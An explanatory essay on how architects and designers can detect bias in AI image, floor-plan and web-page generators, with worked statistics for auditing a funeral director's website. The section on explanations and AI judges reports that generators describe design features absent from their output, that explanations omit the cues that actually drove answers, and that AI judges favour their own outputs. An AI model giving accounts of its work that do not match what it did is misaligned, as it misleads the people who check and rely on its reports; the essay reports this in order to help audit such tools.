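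Existing collections of floor plans are small. *FloorSight* (2026) combines two of them for a total of 73,581 plans, while captioned photographs number in the billions. For 41% of the room pairs in one collection's training data, the researchers couldn't establish whether a door connected the rooms.

Better prompts and local data can help, within limits. Pektaş and Sağlam (2025), in *Semiotics-based Prompt Engineering for Architectural Text-to-Image Generation Processes*, found that analyzing what a building's features mean before writing the prompt produced more relevant pictures, but control and data quality remained problems. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) presents a way to adjust a model toward a particular country and describes two risks: data grouped by country can hide differences within a country, and a stronger adjustment may exaggerate stereotypes.

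### A courtyard house in Yazd

A family in Yazd, Iran, wants a courtyard house. They often have visitors, who should reach the reception room without crossing the courtyard, where the family spends its evenings. Nobody at the front door should be able to see in. Their architect types "traditional courtyard house in Yazd, street view, evening light" into an image generator.

Pakdel, Moradi Nasab and colleagues report in *Linguistic Structure Analysis of Prompts for Generating Iranian Architectural Facades* that Midjourney relies on central courtyards, arches, geometric ornament and water to depict Iranian architecture. From the street, a courtyard and its pool are visible only if the gate is open or the wall is low. The image that best matches the prompt may therefore be one with an open gate or a low wall, which exposes the courtyard the family wants to hide. The architect could check this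 prediction by generating a few dozen views and counting the open gates.

Even a view with the gate closed would settle very little of the brief:

| What the family wants | What a street view shows | What the architect needs |
|---|---|---|
| Few windows facing the street | The windows on that side | A drawing of the front |
| Guests don't cross the courtyard | Nothing | A plan with doors |
| No view in from the front door | Very little | A plan with lines of sight |
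| No windows overlooking the neighbors' courtyard | Nothing, unless both houses are in view | A site plan and a section |
| Shade in the courtyard on July afternoons | Nothing | A section and a sun study |

A floor plan generator can handle more of this, because researchers can represent a plan as a graph, with rooms as points and connections as lines. *FloorSight* records separately whether two rooms share a wall and whether a door joins them. For example, the family's reception room may share a wall with the courtyard but must not have a door to it.

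The usual scores could still fail to reflect the mistake. *Blueprint-Bench* (2025) compares plans partly by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections found in both plans divided by the number found in at least one. The family's plan might have five connections: street to hall, hall to reception room, hall to courtyard, courtyard to family room, and courtyard to kitchen. If a tool moves the reception room's door from the hall to the courtyard, the two plans share four of six connections. The similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, even though guests must now cross the courtyard where the family spends its evenings.

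According to *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (2026), researchers judge plan generators mainly by how closely a plan's graph of adjacent rooms matches the requested one. If that graph records only shared walls, moving a door wouldn't change the score. The paper proposes testing each plan against explicit rules, with thresholds based on real buildings where no standard supplies them, but an architect would still have to write any rule about guests.

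Architects can also count the doorways between the street and each room. In the family's plan, the reception room is two doorways from the street and the family room is three. After the tool's change, both are three doorways away. *Datça vernacular houses as a rule-governed plan language* (Öz and Öz, 2026) uses J-graphs, which show these counts, to study traditional houses in the Turkish district of Datça.

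For the Yazd house, the architect would do better to draw the plan first and talk the family through an evening with guests. The generator could then help with brick, plaster and light. If the family still loves the open gate in the first picture, the architect should point out that it conflicts with their brief and let them decide which they care about more.

### Prompts for thought

Some architects would say that generated pictures don't need to meet this standard, because nobody builds from them and a misleading one can still suggest a good idea. Atalay treats AI in the sketch phase as a way to explore possible designs, and Janda deliberately uses the models' distortions in a film project. Pishahang and Badiei's results give this view some support, since the tools produced more inventive images without a reference photograph, though those images were also vaguer about the culture.

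This defense works best for architects who know the tradition. An architect from Isfahan will notice a pigeon tower that belongs somewhere else, but one working abroad may carry the error into the design. Early pictures may also limit the ideas that follow, a problem known as design fixation. Many houses have no architect, and a family that takes the picture with the open gate straight to a builder may treat it as the design.

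In *Resistant Data*, Christoforetti (2025), who teaches architecture at Harvard, argues that technology tends to amplify the values a society already has, so architects should decide which of their own values they want to automate. The essay describes a review at which a student criticized architecture for serving automated consumption, and the critics discussed where to put the parking. The student was questioning what the building was for, so better pictures wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

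Christoforetti is more hopeful about the profession's data. Construction drawings use a coded language that developers can't simply scrape from the web, and no institution collects them systematically. Christoforetti thinks this "productive slowness" gives architects time to shape how AI enters their work. The essay includes no measurements, but the small plan collections fit its account. The drawback is that developers can already collect photographs of buildings in bulk, so tools may learn what houses look like long before they learn how people live in them.

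Architects could narrow that gap by publishing plans with notes on how people use the rooms. For courtyard houses, the notes would have to include which door guests use and what they can see from it. A family that wants privacy might reasonably refuse to have its house published.

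## How designers and clients can detect a tool's bias

Canva users noticed the wrong country on their posters because they had written a different one. A default is harder to notice because the designer specified nothing to compare it with. Studies of designers at work suggest that they notice some of what a tool contributes but miss much of it.

### What designers notice unaided

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave 18 designers 20 minutes to develop a product idea around one value, using tools they already knew, such as ChatGPT, and recorded what the designers said while they worked. The researchers judged that 13 of them accepted the tool's suggestions too early, partly because the suggestions combined technical language with the value the designer had named. One designer said the ideas "seemed pretty solid" and realized only later that there had been no thorough search for alternatives.

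The designers were better at spotting harm than at describing what they wanted. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to put their value into concrete terms, but several could tell that a suggestion was wrong before they could explain why. One objected that the AI tool's ideas for user agency gave people only the appearance of choice. The designers also missed problems. A concept meant to support autonomy had no visible way for users to override the AI, and many of the sketches about efficiency had the same automated workflows and prioritized task lists. The researchers attribute this similarity largely to the tools, but nobody in the study worked without AI, so the designers might have drawn similar sketches without it.

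The same research group then tried to help designers notice more. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 cards, each with a definition of a value, such as autonomy, and a question about how a design could support or damage it. Thirty designers watched videos of the toolkit and rated its usefulness 6.47 out of 7, but their likelihood of adopting it 5.57. Most didn't want to leave their usual software for a separate website. Twenty-one also objected to the sliders for scoring each value, and one asked what the difference between a 5 and a 6 on trust would be. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the cards into FigJam, an online whiteboard many designers use.

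Twelve designers then tried the new version on a 45-minute task. Those who saw cards about harm in the first ten minutes changed the core direction of their concept 3.26 times on average, versus 1.84 for the rest. The researchers don't report assigning anyone to see the cards early, so more careful designers may have looked sooner. The averages are also odd, because whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people can't average 3.26 or 1.84. Either the researchers counted in a way they don't describe or the figures contain a mistake. Thinking about harm early takes little effort, so it is worth trying, but this study doesn't show how much it helps.

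Even a designer who notices a fault may copy it. Song's essay *Fixation by Design*, in Harvard Design Magazine, describes a 1991 experiment in which researchers showed engineering students a design for a spill-proof coffee cup, pointed out its flaws, and asked for new designs. The flaws kept reappearing, an effect the researchers called design fixation. Song sees something similar in class. A student arrives with an unresolved spatial idea and generates an image. Forty minutes later, the student is refining the image and has often forgotten the best parts of the idea.

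The essay also cites a newer experiment, *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), in which 60 people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch chatbot avatars. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney. Two raters counted how many of the example's features reappeared in each sketch. The study's statistical model implies about 3.3 copied features in a typical sketch without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney.

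Song reports that people using AI also had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those without it. The averages match this, but the evidence on number and variety is weak, and the image-search group did worse than the Midjourney group on both. Much of the problem may therefore come from looking at finished pictures early, whether or not AI made them. The study used a version of Midjourney from before mid-2023, and newer generators produce more polished pictures, which could make fixation stronger.

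Before they see the first page, designers should decide what they will check and write it down. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) suggests one reason for the written record: when people design with an AI tool, it can be hard to tell afterwards whose idea a feature was.

### Turning values into things to count

Suppose a funeral director wants a new website, and the designer is considering an AI page generator. The client wants prices to be easy to find, no pressure on grieving families, and a welcome for people of any faith. Nobody can count these as they stand. The designer can rewrite them as faults, which the 18 designers found easier to recognize than ideals:

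| What the client wants | What to count | Who or what can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are easy to find | Pages that ask for a phone number before showing a price | Software, with a check by hand |
| No pressure on families | Pages with a countdown or a warning about limited availability | Software for known phrases, people for the rest |
| A welcome for any faith | Pages whose pictures or text assume a Christian funeral | People, including some from other faiths |
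| A page that looks like this firm | Pages with purple as the main color | Software |
| Correct facts | Differences from the names, prices and phone number supplied | Software |

The designer and client also need to agree on what result is acceptable. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of image-model audits, criticizes automated audits that treat equal shares as fair without justifying that target. For example, a firm in a mostly Hindu neighborhood would have little reason to aim for equal numbers of churches, mosques and temples. For the price list, the target is every page.

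Checking a tool for some values requires more than one measurement. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared generated people with census data and separately measured their skin tones. Of the models tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo departed most from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. A designer who made only one of these measurements would have ranked it either worst or best.

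### Thirty pages from a bare prompt

The designer can now give the tool the shortest realistic request, such as "a website for a funeral director", and generate 30 pages. Five pages from each of six wordings are better than 30 from one, because small changes in wording can matter, as Balestrio found with "a human being" and "someone". Each page should come from a new session with any memory feature switched off, and the designer should keep every page, including the ugly ones.

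Suppose 24 of the 30 pages are purple. The share is 80%, but another 30 pages would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for shares, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, the interval runs from 63% to 90%. The designer can safely say that purple is the tool's usual choice, but not whether it appears on two-thirds or nine-tenths of pages. With 240 purple pages out of 300, the interval would narrow to 75–84%.

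The interval accounts only for chance variation in the pages the tool produced. It is valid only if the pages are independent and the tool stays the same. If one wording gives five purple pages and another gives none, the designer should report the wordings separately, because the overall figure depends on which wordings the audit included.

If none of the 30 pages has a countdown, the tool could still be adding one to almost one page in ten. A tool that adds countdowns at a rate r has a (1 − r)³⁰ chance of producing 30 clean pages, which is still 5% when r is 9.5%. This upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 ÷ n for n clean pages. Getting it down to 1% takes about 300 clean pages, so someone should still check the page that goes online.

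Comparing results side by side can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes a five-person test of an interface that shows pictures from several image models together. One participant looked at a single model's pictures of an intern in Pittsburgh and noticed only that all the workers were outdoors. The same person then saw them alongside other models' pictures and noticed that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. A pattern found this way needs to be confirmed with a new batch of pictures, since almost any batch contains some coincidence.

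### Changing one detail at a time

To find out what a tool responds to, the designer can change one detail of the prompt and keep the rest the same. For example, the designer could move the funeral director from Belfast to Mumbai, or make the client an accountant. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that three experts who worked this way found 20 concepts with a possible gender bias. Two experts also noticed that Nigerian women seemed to appear more often in traditional clothing.

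Suppose 24 of 30 pages for funeral directors are purple, but only 15 of 30 for accountants. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

This gives a range of 7 to 53 points, so the tool probably treats the two clients differently, but the difference could be small. A designer who compares 20 unrelated features has about a 64% chance of finding at least one difference this convincing through luck alone. It helps to choose two or three comparisons in advance and retest any surprising result.

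The same method can sometimes show which layer causes the bias. If the developer offers the model through a programming interface, the designer can generate 30 pages with a published instruction file, such as Anthropic's design skill, and 30 without it. If the pages made without the file are purple and those made with it aren't, the purple comes from the model's training. If the finished product produces purple pages and the model alone doesn't, the cause is something the product adds or changes, perhaps a system prompt, a rewritten request or a different temperature.

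Many design tools don't let users identify or control the underlying model. According to *Vibe to Code* (2026), Figma doesn't disclose which model runs its page generator, Figma Make, and users can't control the model's version or temperature. An audit can therefore show that Figma Make's output is biased, but can't establish much about the source of the bias.

Checking content that the client supplied doesn't require statistics, because even one wrong price is a fault. On a web page, software can compare the text with the approved copy character by character. For a picture or a flattened poster, a person should make the comparison, because AI models may report what they expect to see. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that models answered every counting question about ordinary pictures correctly, but averaged 17% on altered versions, which included animals and logos. A client's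 logo with an extra stripe is the same kind of altered picture. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Code checks and human coders

The easiest way to count signs of a tool's bias is to run fixed checks on a site's code, as Krebs did with Show HN sites. These checks work for colors, typefaces, known phrases and whether a price list comes before a form. They miss anything that leaves no clear trace in the code, such as a condescending tone.

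Using software to label people in pictures requires more caution. Balestrio recounts a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, which were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. The vendors named in the audit later reduced these errors. If someone had used such a classifier to audit generated pictures, the results would have mixed the classifier's errors with the generator's bias.

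Human coders can judge aspects of a design that software can't count. At least two people should label every page independently, without knowing which prompt produced it. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, ask coders whether the interface violates what a person could reasonably expect and, if so, exactly how it harms them. The second question would help with the disputed red buttons in generated shops, because a coder who can't say how a button's color hinders the customer shouldn't mark the button.

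Coders can agree on most pages and still be unreliable. Suppose two people check 30 pages for pressure on families and give the same answer on 27. If both marked the same three pages and disagreed on three others, Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure used for the shop components, is 0.61. If they never marked the same page, alpha is about zero, and they need a clearer rule before anyone uses their count.

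When the people a page is for judge its pictures, they may disagree because the pictures mean different things to them, not because someone made a coding error. A Hindu widow and a hospice chaplain, for example, may react differently to a picture of candles. The designer should record the reasons for their reactions, as Kiden and colleagues did with pictures of birthday parties, instead of averaging the reactions.

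### Explanations and AI judges

A designer can also ask the tool to explain its choices, but the explanation may not match the interface. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with 120 interfaces from five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel's v0. About 25% of the stated design reasoning didn't appear in the finished interface, and the figure was 34% for interactive features. For example, an explanation might describe tabs that work from the keyboard when the interface has none. The researchers warn that a persuasive explanation can make people check the page less carefully.

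A tool's explanation of its design choices is more useful as a list of claims to test than as an account of what caused them, because it may omit the bias. Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading cues in a prompt changed a model's answers, but the model's explanations didn't mention the cues. If a model says it chose purple because purple conveys dignity, the designer has a possible reason for the choice but still doesn't know what caused it.

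AI judges can score hundreds of pages for little money, and the best now catch many obvious faults. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on web pages that software had deliberately damaged, for example by spoiling the spacing. Shown the original and damaged versions of a page, the best model, Claude Opus 5, picked out the damaged one about 91% of the time. But it named exactly the right types of fault and marked every affected area in only 24.7% of cases. Although strict, this second test is close to what a designer would need from a written critique.

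Overall scores were less useful. For the seven leading models, they correlated with professional designers' rankings at between 0.50 and 0.57. When Deng and colleagues asked two of these models to score the damaged pages, the overall score stayed the same for more than 80% of them. An auditor should therefore ask an AI judge to compare two pages instead of rating one. The auditor should also repeat each comparison with the order reversed, because *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) cites evidence that position and length influence such judges.

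Screenshots also show only part of a design. In *PerceptUI* (2026), judges that saw only screenshots agreed poorly with people's preferences between generated pages, possibly because some preferences depended on how the pages worked. An AI agent that clicks through a site can examine more of the design. Sun and colleagues built one to examine how 456 data brokers handle requests for personal data. It recognized several kinds of obstruction well, but security checks stopped it on some sites, and it judged visual prominence poorly. Such an agent might count the steps needed to cancel a funeral plan but miss that the cancel link is pale gray.

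An AI judge may also share the bias it is supposed to find. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures, then score their own captions and one another's. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model wrote, they found that every model scored its own captions higher than expected. Combining several judges reduced the effect.

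Other studies found weaker self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges were only slightly more lenient toward text from their own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no advantage for a judge's own model, but found that judges share a preference for model-written text in general. None of these studies tested judges on web pages. If the shared preference extends to design, it is a more serious problem than self-preference, because a panel of judges from different companies would have it too. For example, they might all have learned from the same web pages that a purple gradient looks professional.

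The methods compare as follows, assuming that a coder needs five minutes per page:

| Method | Cost | What it misses | Use in finding the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code checks | A few hours to write, then almost nothing per page | Tone, meaning, most pictures | Good, because large samples are cheap |
| Two human coders | About 5 hours for 30 pages | Rare faults, and ones the coders don't recognize | Good for large differences |
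| Requested explanations | Almost nothing | Choices the model doesn't mention | Poor, though they can suggest a test |
| AI judges | Little per page, plus people to check a sample | Fine detail, and tastes they share with the generator | Uncertain, because the judge's own bias may affect the comparison |

None of the four methods can show which layer a bias comes from without a controlled comparison, such as running the same model with and without an instruction file. For the funeral director, code checks on a large batch and two people reading 30 pages would cover most of the list. An AI judge is worth adding only if it agrees with the two people on a sample they have already labeled.

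### What to do with a finding

If most pages come out purple, the designer can supply the firm's brand file. OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models to follow an existing style or the client's brief, but a general model may not notice when a page departs from them. *GUIDE* (2026) used 2,071 interfaces from 52 design systems, which are companies' collections of visual rules and parts. A small model built for the purpose predicted whether designs conformed up to 11% better than GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiment tested checking rather than generation, so the designer should generate another 30 pages with the brand file and count the purple ones again.

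A second remedy is to state the values in the prompt. *AlignUI* (2026) collected 720 preferences from 50 people about how interfaces should behave, and had a model consult them before designing. More than 70 other people rated the results as closer to users' preferences than the same model's unaided designs. By contrast, the prompt listing twelve human values for generated shops had no clear effect overall. Specific preferences may be easier for a model to follow than values such as "autonomy", although the two studies measured different things.

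*Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) points out that designers often don't know which choices they need to specify, which makes such a prompt difficult to write. The 30 pages help designers identify those choices. If all of them show a price list and 12 are written for a Christian funeral, the prompt needs a sentence about religion but not one about prices.

Switching to another model is a reasonable next step, and the large differences between image models suggest it can work well for pictures. The gain may be smaller for web pages. Imteyaz and colleagues found that five tools given the same task produced pages with similar layouts but more varied colors. A new tool might therefore fix the purple but keep the row of three cards. It could also have faults the old one didn't, so it needs the whole audit.

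The designer can also choose not to use the tool for part of the work, as Dove did for pictures of women. The funeral director could photograph the actual chapel and staff and use the generator only for layout. This removes the generator's influence on how people are shown, though a photographer makes choices about that too. The fixation experiment also suggests sketching before opening the tool, though it didn't test that order.

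A contract can specify who checks for bias. It could require the designer to name the tool and version, compare all supplied text with the approved copy, and repeat an agreed count when the developer changes the model. It could also state who pays for a reprint. Requirements that are easy to check, such as a price on every page, are more practical than a promise of "unbiased AI", which would be almost impossible to enforce. Studies of whether such clauses improve designs are hard to find.

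### Tools that ask before they assume

An audit finds bad guesses after the tool has made them. A tool could also ask questions before guessing. The fixation research gives a reason to prefer this, since a question doesn't put a finished picture in front of the designer. *ToMigo* (2026) chooses questions by looking for design topics the user hasn't mentioned yet, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to get the most useful information from a limited number of questions.

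The best evidence on cost comes from Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026), in *Brief2Design*. Their tool extracts requirements from a client's brief, suggests missing ones and lets the designer choose elements before it generates the full image. Twelve designers used it and an ordinary chat tool, with 15 minutes to produce two proposals for each brief:

| | Asks and structures first | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, detailed brief | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
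| Finished, open brief | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Minutes per image, detailed brief | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per image, open brief | 3.1 | 2.2 |

A confusing submission form may explain some of the unfinished tasks, and designers would probably get faster with practice. They rated the extraction of requirements 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness. Their prompts became more varied, but the images did not become measurably more varied. Kikuchi and Ogawa think their similarity score doesn't capture differences in layout. The image model may also have returned to the same look whatever the prompt said, in which case better questions alone wouldn't solve the problem.

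Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much trouble it would cause. For example, if a tool wrongly assumed a Christian funeral 40% of the time, and replacing the pictures and text took 20 minutes, the designer would lose 8 minutes on average without the question, while answering it would take perhaps 15 seconds. If the tool picked the wrong corner radius for a button just as often, but fixing it took 10 seconds, the designer would lose only 4 seconds on average, so the question would waste time. The designer can estimate the chance of a wrong guess from the 30 pages. If a grieving family is the first to notice the mistake, the harm is much greater than 20 minutes of lost work.

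A tool's questions can also contain defaults. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a tool that asks visual questions and offers possible answers. Its users picked an offered answer 645 times and wrote their own only 31 times. The options may have suited them, or writing an answer may have been too much trouble. If such a tool offers the funeral director a church, a candle and a sunset, most people will pick one of the three. The designer should therefore still count how many of the finished pages assume a Christian funeral.
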